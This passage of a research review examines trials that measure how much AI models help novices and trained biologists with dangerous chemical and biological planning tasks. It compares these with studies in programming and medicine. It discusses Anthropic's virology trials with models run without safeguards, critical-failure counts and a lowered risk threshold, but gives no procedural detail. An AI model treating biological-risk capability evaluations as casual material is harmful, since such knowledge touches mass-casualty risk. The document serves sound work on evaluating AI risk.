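In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported a much larger study of non-experts. They invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and obtained 527 usable "red teams" (participants acting as potential attackers) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. They compared a pre-release model with internet access, using three conditions.

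They also asked registrants about their experience with language models and tried to balance experience levels across the three conditions. This sample is better suited than the laboratory trial's to testing whether AI experience affects uplift, although the biology participants would be only part of the 527. It is less suitable for testing the effect of domain expertise, because the entry rules allowed only a narrow range of expertise.

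A November 2026 trial shows how a study of novices can fail to measure uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a hypothetical planning exercise in biology for which the developers of Beam, an AI model, gave ten people access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

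The low scores suggest that neither model made most of these novices competent at the task. But the trial had no internet-only arm, so it cannot show what either model added to a web search. Because 17 of the 20 participants got the lowest possible score, the trial also could not detect partial progress or show which novices came closer to succeeding.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. None of these trials tests this claim. In the laboratory trial, the estimate for biology experience is in the opposite direction, but its interval is wide enough to be consistent with the claim.

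## Trials with trained biologists

Since OpenAI's 2024 study, most of the evidence on trained biologists who use a model has come from Anthropic. In several trials since November 2025, the company has asked PhD-level biologists to plan difficult work on paper, some with a Claude model and some with only the internet. It publishes the results in the system cards for its new models. The trials are small, but they are the best evidence so far on whether AI still helps people who have scientific training and can search the internet.

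### The virology planning trials

In the main series, participants had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a demanding virology procedure. They had PhD-level training in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme, which lists 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the whole procedure. The AI groups used versions of the models without the usual safeguards, so refusals were less of a problem than for the students in OpenAI's trial.

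Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected partners in April 2026, gives results for three models.

| Model | People with AI | People with internet only | Days in which to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | The same 6 | 3 | 4.3 |

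The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet-only group. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reports significantly fewer critical failures among people with a model. With groups of 12 and 6, a difference has to be at least about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the gain in this sample must have been large. Small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, so the true gain may be smaller.

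No participant produced a plan that would have worked. All but two participants' plans had at least four critical failures, and the best plans had two. If Anthropic had counted only complete successes, every group would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. The trial is therefore evidence that AI improved the biologists' plans, but not that it enabled them to produce one that would work.

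Comparisons between rounds may be unreliable. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was newer and Anthropic considered it stronger at biology. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, which could have caused the difference. Each group also had only ten people, so a few able participants could have changed the averages.

The size of the uplift is also uncertain, because the card shows the scores of the two internet-only groups only in a chart and gives no average for either in the text. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, puts the control group's score at 0.27 of the available marks, while another summary puts it at 0.37. The figures may be for different control groups, since the chart covers both. Dividing the AI group's score by the lower figure gives a ratio 37% larger than using the higher one, so neither ratio is worth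 quoting.

Anthropic's description of the trial also doesn't mention random assignment or a pre-test, so the biologists in the AI groups may have been stronger to begin with. The card doesn't report whether the graders knew who had used a model.

### Did the biologists improve on the model?

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times without a human participant, using a wider set of tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model, and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' scores. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that novices often did worse than models working alone.

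If biological training helps people correct a model's mistakes, biologists with a model should do better than the model alone. On average, these biologists did not, which suggests that they missed many of its errors or introduced new ones. But the model had more tools when it worked alone, and five runs are too few to rank it against people with confidence. The best biologist also had two critical failures, while the best of the five runs had three, so at least one person may have improved on the model's work.

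The participants' training may also not have been in the right field, since Anthropic describes them as biologists, not virologists.

### The creative biology trial

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a second trial with 20 molecular biologists with PhDs. It split them into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological methods. Anthropic wanted to find out whether a model could raise strong researchers to the level of world-class experts.

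The group with the model scored about twice as high and produced more of the best reports. Several experts graded each report independently, and they did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the result concerning only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. It reports no significance test for the doubling, although it did test Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5 and found no significant difference.

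Some of the higher marks in these trials may reflect more detailed writing. OpenAI had the same worry in 2024, when people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes this problem in an automated virology test. The model scored slightly lower than an older one, partly because its shorter answers left out small steps that earned marks, but Anthropic did not think it had become less capable. A model that writes out every small step could likewise raise a biologist's mark without improving her plan much. The count of critical failures is less affected, because extra detail doesn't cancel a serious mistake.

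Even so, people with AI did better in both trials, which had different tasks and mostly different marking. Trained biologists who can search the web therefore probably still gain from recent models when they plan work on paper. A model that only repeated what a competent search would find should have helped them much less.

### Why these gains can't be set beside the novices'

The biologists' doubling is a ratio of average marks, while the figure of 4.16 for the novices tested by Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio for correct answers. Comparing the two therefore does not show that novices gain about twice as much.

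Even two ratios of the same kind would mislead if the groups start from different levels. Biologists who earn 40% of the marks with only the internet could multiply their score by at most 2.5, while novices who start at 5% could multiply theirs by up to 20.

A better scale would not make the two trials comparable, because they differed in almost every other way too. Zhang's novices answered questions and solved computer problems, with time limits of up to 13 hours, and graders mostly checked accuracy. Anthropic's biologists wrote long plans that experts judged. The novices used public models from mid-2025, some of which refused requests, while the biologists used later models without safeguards.

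Anthropic's earlier planning trial with novices is closer in style to the virology trial, but the two still differ. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the novices had up to two days to draft a plan, which Deloitte graded. Their task covered a broad sequence of activities, while the virology trial concentrated on one specialised procedure. A larger uplift in one trial could be due to the participants, the task or the model.

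For a fair comparison, Anthropic would need to give novices the same virology task, model, time limit and graders, and include an internet-only novice arm. Most novices would probably make nearly every critical failure with or without a model, so the task would also need easier parts on which they could show progress.

### Specialists and generalists

The Mythos Preview card does not split any of its virology results by specialism, search skill or experience with AI. The cards for two later models compare specialists with other biologists, but everyone in those comparisons had AI.

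In a trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs scored higher than all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

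That is possible, but the exercise had no teams without AI, so nobody knows whether specialists would have outperformed generalists without it. In OpenAI's first study, experts with only the internet barely outscored students. If specialists would have had little advantage on this task, the model had little to make up for. The result could also be due to chance. If specialism made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places 20% of the time.

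In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, but that specialists keep a small edge because they notice technical details and suggest alternatives. For example, specialists pointed out a design trade-off that the model had not flagged.

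The two exercises gave different results on whether specialists or generalists did better, which is unsurprising with so few teams. In both, any gap between the groups was modest when each had a model and a skilled operator. A generalist working without an operator might have used the model much less effectively, so the exercises can't show how much a biologist's own skill at using AI affects her uplift.

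Graders estimated that the plans written with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. In the later exercise, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These opinions suggest a large benefit, but they are weaker evidence than results from an internet-only arm would be. People who have just finished a task with a tool may find it hard to judge how they would have managed without it.

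### Does the model help most where people know least?

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe Mythos Preview and rate its usefulness. Several independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". If they are right, uplift should be largest for novices, and experts should gain most when they work outside their own fields.

One of the experts suggested another explanation, that people have trouble recognising a model's errors in subjects they don't know. A virologist sees the mistakes in an answer about virology, but she may think an equally flawed answer about statistics is excellent. She would then believe the model helps more with statistics only because she knows less about it. A trial with graded answers could tell these explanations apart, but user ratings cannot.

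In a small 2025 experiment, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological development that was new to them. Those who used a model did slightly worse than those who did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. False statements from the model misled some participants despite their scientific training.

These biologists were experts by qualification but close to novices on this question. They could follow a technical argument, and perhaps find it convincing, without knowing the facts that would have shown it was wrong. A specialist in the topic might have rejected the same answer immediately. A trial that defined expertise by academic degree would count both as experts.

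The later system cards contain similar observations. Anthropic reports that users who know how to challenge Mythos 5.1 catch its errors more often, while others carry those errors into their plans. Some of the company's science fellows also tested the model and found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. In the Mythos Preview exercises, graders noted that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea at length without questioning it; an expert is less likely to propose such an idea.

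Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5 also hint that expertise increases the benefit. Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. None were specialists in the subject of the trial, but Anthropic reports a significant uplift. Specialists who tested the model separately rated its help more highly than the non-specialists did. Anthropic concluded that the model performed at a level "commensurate with the user's scientific expertise".

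This does not fit easily with Anthropic's claim in the same card that the model cancelled out specialist knowledge in the crop exercise. Both could be true if expertise matters more in some tasks than others, or if the operators in the crop exercise supplied the skill that generalists lacked. The chemistry evidence also compares ratings from different people doing different exercises. With only three chemists in the internet-only group, the trial could not show whether better chemists gained more.

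### RAND's mixed teams

RAND's 2024 study was an early attempt to include people with different amounts of biology and AI experience. Its main comparison had 36 participants in teams of three, ranging from experts to novices. Teams scored slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was significant. Participants used public versions of the models, so refusals may have reduced any benefit.

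Because participants worked in teams, the study has far fewer independent results than people. If each team of three writes one plan and receives one score, 36 people produce only 12 scores. Readers also can't tell from a team's score which member made the difference. If a team with a biologist and a skilled chatbot user does well, the biologist may have caught the model's errors, the chatbot user may have obtained better answers, or the team may have worked well together.

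RAND also tested a few extra teams with other backgrounds, including the one with extensive AI experience that scored almost twice as high as its counterparts. That result is a reason to measure skill at using AI in later trials, but one team is too few to show how much that skill matters.

### How Anthropic draws conclusions about experts

Outside critics have paid more attention to Anthropic's safety decisions than to its estimates of uplift, but Anthropic uses those estimates to make the decisions. When it released Opus 4.5, it concluded that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, partly because the result of the virology trial was below a preset threshold. One critic objected that the decision seemed to rest mostly on this written trial, and that the model was extremely close to the threshold.

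At that time, Anthropic would have treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 is below the old threshold but well above the new one. Anthropic made the change before it published that result, and its reason is plausible, since a plan with four fatal mistakes would fail. But moving a threshold as results approach it makes the original commitment less informative, and readers cannot independently check what the right level is.

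In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down" and might not lead to the right decision for a stronger model. Reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but objected that this conclusion depended heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them rated the model's help with chemistry. One gave it a score of zero, while the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

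The reviewers also wanted outsiders to check the biological and chemical evidence before release, as outsiders had done for some other risks. Anthropic does not appear to have answered these criticisms directly. But it had conceded part of the argument in the Mythos Preview card, acknowledging that its assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgement because models now score so highly on many of the objective tests.

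In the Mythos 5 card, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold by substituting for scarce world-class expertise, not by making existing experts faster or more successful. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. A model can therefore fall below the threshold and still give experts a large uplift, so a below-threshold finding is not evidence that experts gain little.

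The same applies to the exercises in which no participant produced a workable plan. They show that biologists with a model did not reach a certain level, but without an internet-only arm they can't show how much the model helped. In one such exercise with Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a severe biological scenario, and the graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. But specialists who worked with the model during red teaming could consistently develop largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies existing capability, though those specialists might have produced feasible scenarios without it.

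### The missing trials

A literature review in May 2026 found 11 relevant uplift trials, none of which tested trained biologists in a physical laboratory. No such trial appears to have been published since. Anthropic's published trials with PhD-level participants have all tested planning. It is also funding longer studies of practical laboratory skill, which may eventually help.

A laboratory trial could give quite different results, because trained biologists have the manual skills to act on good advice. They may also notice sooner when an experiment is going wrong and describe the problem better to the model. On routine procedures, however, they might succeed so often without AI that it could improve their results only slightly. Researchers would need tasks that are difficult for experienced people, but these would cost more, and most novices would score near the minimum on them.

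The review's author suggested repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models and adding people with some experience, such as biology undergraduates. This is probably more practical than starting with senior scientists, because undergraduates are easier to recruit and would still widen the range of experience enough to improve the chance of detecting whether AI's effect varies with experience. The cloning task, on which the models often gave wrong advice, would be a good one to use for this comparison.

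The same review concluded that novices have the most to gain from AI, while people with experience probably achieve the most with it. It also suggested that experts gain more than moderately experienced people, relying on OpenAI's comparison and on qualitative impressions from other studies. The trials published so far cannot settle either claim about gains, because the groups used different models or did different tasks.

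Search skill remains the least studied part of the question. Anthropic's internet-only biologists presumably varied in search skill, which could explain some of the spread in their scores. A short search test before the next virology trial would add little to the 16 hours each participant spends. Groups of about ten are too small to show reliably whether good searchers gain less from AI, but Anthropic could combine results from several rounds if it kept the task, the test and the time limit the same.

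## Evidence from medicine and programming

Researchers in other fields have compared AI with web search, and several have split their results by education, experience or familiarity with the task. In the most useful experiments, the comparison group could search the web or consult its usual reference sources, much like the internet-only arm of a biology trial.

### A chatbot against a search engine

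*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) randomly assigned 95 people to use either a chatbot running GPT-3.5 or Google Search. Participants had to find the name of the first woman in space and her age at the time, list five websites for booking a particular flight, and check three statements from a news article. The chatbot users took about 11 minutes in total and the Google users about 19.

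| Average score out of 10 | Chatbot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | 10 | 8.19 |
| Flight websites | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Checking statements | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| All three tasks | 8.55 | 8.77 |

On the first and third tasks, people with more education scored higher with Google, but education made little difference to scores with the chatbot. On the question about the first woman in space, people with doctorates did about equally well with either tool, and everyone else did better with the chatbot. When checking statements, people at every level of education did worse with the chatbot than with Google, and the gap was largest for the most educated.

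The rules of the experiment partly explain this pattern. Participants could use only the tool they were given and had to avoid relying on their own knowledge. Anyone who accepted the chatbot's answers got the chatbot's score, whatever their education, so the people who would have done best with Google had the least to gain. All the chatbot users also got full marks on the first task, so the most educated could not outscore the others on it.

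In a biology trial, participants in the AI arm can also search the web, so a good searcher could catch some of the chatbot's mistakes. One statement in the third task gave the wrong closing date for a climate conference, and 71% of the chatbot users accepted it as true. A web search or a better question would have exposed the error. The chatbot agreed with the false date when Xu and colleagues asked whether the statement was true, but gave the right date when they asked when the conference took place.

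Xu and colleagues compared education levels in charts but did not report a test of the interaction between tool and education. With 95 people split across two tools and several education levels, some groups must have been very small. Education is also a poor substitute for a test of search skill, since the historians struggled to evaluate websites despite their education.

Two newer comparisons measured what people had learned rather than how well they performed while using the tool. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who had studied a topic with ChatGPT averaged 11.62 on a knowledge test, compared with 12.86 for people who had used Google (one-sided p = 0.069). The trend was similar after adjusting for prior knowledge, but that adjustment doesn't test whether the difference between the tools depended on prior knowledge. The reported figures imply only about 30 participants, which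 is too few to test this.

*Search or Chat?* (2026) describes a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which 10,462 participants developed shallower knowledge from LLM summaries than from web searches. This could matter in a laboratory trial lasting weeks, where participants need to build on what they learned earlier, but it matters less when someone has an hour to answer a question.

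### Programmers on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The best evidence on prior knowledge comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. The programmers could use search engines either way. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

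Before starting each task in the second half of the trial, the programmers also rated how familiar they were with that type of work and how much documentation or web searching they would need. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, and more on tasks they could do from memory than on tasks that required looking things up.

The same 16 people did both kinds of task, so differences between people can't explain why AI was less useful on the familiar ones. The tasks may still have differed in other ways, such as size.

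The result for looking things up is especially relevant to search skill. It fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the task on which novices already had the key paper, which was that AI helps less when there is little to search for. But Becker and colleagues call their evidence on familiarity only moderate. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and warn that the trial was too small to test them all reliably.

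The programmers' comments fit the pattern. One programmer, who was using a feature for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said AI could not outdo the person who maintains a very specialised part of a project.

Their overall impressions were less reliable. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced that time by 20%. Experienced people can therefore misjudge even whether a tool helped or hindered them, which is another reason to be cautious about the opinions of the biologists in Anthropic's exercises.

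*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an experiment on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The comparison group could search the internet and use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. People with Copilot finished 55.8% faster (95% interval 21% to 89%). The benefit was larger for people with less programming experience, but also for older programmers and those who spent more hours a day programming. Years of experience and daily hours are both plausible measures of skill, but they had opposite relationships with the benefit.

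The Copilot task was to write a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that the model's training data probably included many similar examples, whereas their own participants worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The two trials also used different AI tools and different measures of experience. We therefore can't use the gap between a 56% speed-up and a 19% slowdown to estimate how much expertise matters. The comparisons within each trial are more informative, and in both, people with less relevant experience gained more or lost less.

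### When participants won't work without AI

Newer tools may have turned the slowdown into a speed-up. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate is statistically significant.

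METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the benefit. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most.

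Biology trials could develop the same problem. A biologist who relies on a model every day may refuse to join a trial that could put them in the internet-only arm for 16 hours. If experts decline for this reason more often than novices, the trial will underestimate experts' uplift more than novices', and novices will appear to gain more even if they don't. Researchers should therefore record who declines, and why, separately for each group.

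### Experienced programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers using a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the first time. All of them could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write a full, correct solution. Twenty-nine had at least seven years of programming experience and only four had three years or less, so they were more like biologists working outside their specialism than like novices.

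AI did not make participants significantly faster (p = 0.39). All 26 people with AI finished both tasks within 35 minutes, as did 22 of the 26 without it. If AI had no effect on who finished, there would be about a 6% chance that all four people who ran out of time were in the group without it. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower (p = 0.010). It scored lower at every level of coding experience, but there were too few people at the lowest level to show whether experience changed the size of the gap.

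In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were significantly faster, and 90% of them finished, compared with 60% of those without it. Recordings showed that several people without AI got stuck on ordinary features of the programming language that had nothing to do with the new library. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone hints about those features, and the main study found no significant difference in speed. Small pilots often exaggerate effects, so the hints may not fully explain the change. But the change is what we would expect if AI had helped in the pilot mostly by supplying basic knowledge that some participants lacked.

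People with the same assistant also used it differently. Four let it do all the work, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been better programmers from the start.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In two online pilots, 35% and then, despite stricter warnings, about 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Cheating on that scale would hide much of the uplift. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

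### What doctors and the public lose

In medicine, researchers have compared the scores of both experts and lay people with the score of the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses.

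Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, and most of them chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site.

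| | Model alone | People with a model | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: score for diagnostic reasoning | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Public: named a relevant condition | 95% | Under 34.5% | Somewhat under 50% |
| Public: chose the right level of care | 56% | Under 44.2% | About 43% |

Members of the public using a model scored at least 60 percentage points below the models alone at naming a relevant condition, while doctors using GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. This difference partly reflects where each group started. A doctor who ignored GPT-4 completely would still score about 74%, which is only 18 points below GPT-4 alone. Doctors with access to GPT-4 gained about two of those 18 points. Members of the public who used a model did significantly worse at naming conditions than those without one.

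Bean and colleagues examined where information was lost when the public used the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of these conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario. Participants often left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people gave GPT-4o nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and got opposite advice. GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care only to the one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

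Participants lost even more when choosing an answer, since at most about half of the correct suggestions can have reached their final answers. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those participants listed, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some may have seen a correct suggestion and not bothered to write it down. The researchers also asked about medical expertise, internet habits and experience with LLMs. Their data are public, so others could test whether any of these changed the effect of having a model.

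The reason the doctors gained so little is less clear. They had the full case and could have given all of it to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists several possible reasons, including poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and rejection of correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of them. If doctors did reject correct suggestions, expertise can make people worse at accepting a correct answer, contrary to the usual argument for why experts should gain more. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several rounds, so the model's 92% score partly reflects their skill at using AI.

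Goh and colleagues split their results by training and by how often doctors used LLMs. Doctors still in training gained 3 points and fully trained doctors gained 0.5, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Doctors who used LLMs more than once a month gained 5 points, and the others lost 0.5. This 5.5-point gap is in the direction we would expect if skill at using AI matters, but its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 19.

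A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on how to treat and manage patients. Again, everyone had conventional resources and half also had GPT-4. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), and doctors who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case. The gain is 4.5 points larger than in diagnosis, but the interval for the difference is about −3 to 12, so the trials don't show that GPT-4 helps doctors more with treatment than with diagnosis.

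### Why workplace studies are a weaker guide

Shen and Tamkin describe studies of consulting and legal work in which less skilled workers gained most from AI, as in the workplace studies mentioned earlier. They also describe an exception among small business owners in Kenya, where advice from GPT-4 improved the results of high performers and worsened those of low performers.

Most of these studies were not designed to compare AI with web search, and their tasks have little in common with research. Someone who writes a business email without AI has to write the text herself, even if she can search the web. AI therefore helps her largely by doing the writing, whereas a biology trial tests what AI adds for people who are trying to find, judge and combine information. Call-centre workers also deal with many similar problems, so good answers to common questions can help a beginner catch up quickly.

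*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* is closer to research because its participants were teaching themselves a technical subject. Neither prior knowledge nor university grades predicted how much they gained from an LLM. The best predictor was their ability to get good answers from it, then filter and check them. People who lacked this ability gained little or did worse. However, the study compared the LLM with "traditional resources", a broader category than web search, so it can't show what AI adds to searching.

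### What carries over to biology

Novices in biology probably also have difficulty getting answers out of a model, because they too have to decide which details to mention and which suggestions to believe. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between models alone and people using them. Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by simulating novices. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real users did, and its success on a given scenario did not predict theirs.

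The harm that the public suffered from using models is less likely to occur in difficult biology. Bean and colleagues chose common illnesses whose symptoms people could describe in everyday language, and the NHS website explains many such illnesses clearly, so people without a model succeeded almost half the time. The biology novices tested by Zhang and colleagues succeeded only about 5% of the time with the internet alone, so there were few correct answers that a model could replace with wrong ones. On easier biology questions with good web pages, AI might add little or even reduce accuracy, particularly for people who search well.

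The larger gains among less experienced programmers may not extend to laboratory work, because programmers can run an AI's code and see within seconds whether it fails, even if they don't understand it. A novice growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake and still not know which step caused it. Biology tasks done on a computer are closer to programming, although a program can run without errors and still give the wrong biological answer.

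The trials with doctors provide little evidence about search skill, because the written cases already contained the facts about each patient. They are better evidence of how experts weigh a model's suggestions against their own opinions. Even that evidence is limited, because the doctors were working on the kind of problem they deal with every day, unlike many of the biologists in Anthropic's trials.

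The finding that AI is less useful on familiar tasks could apply to biologists too, but METR measured time, and most biology trials measure success or quality. An expert who can finish a familiar task without help may still benefit from having a model check her work. Biology researchers could test whether the finding applies by giving each participant several tasks and collecting METR's two ratings for each one. Before learning whether they will have AI for a task, participants would rate their familiarity with it and how much searching they expect to need.
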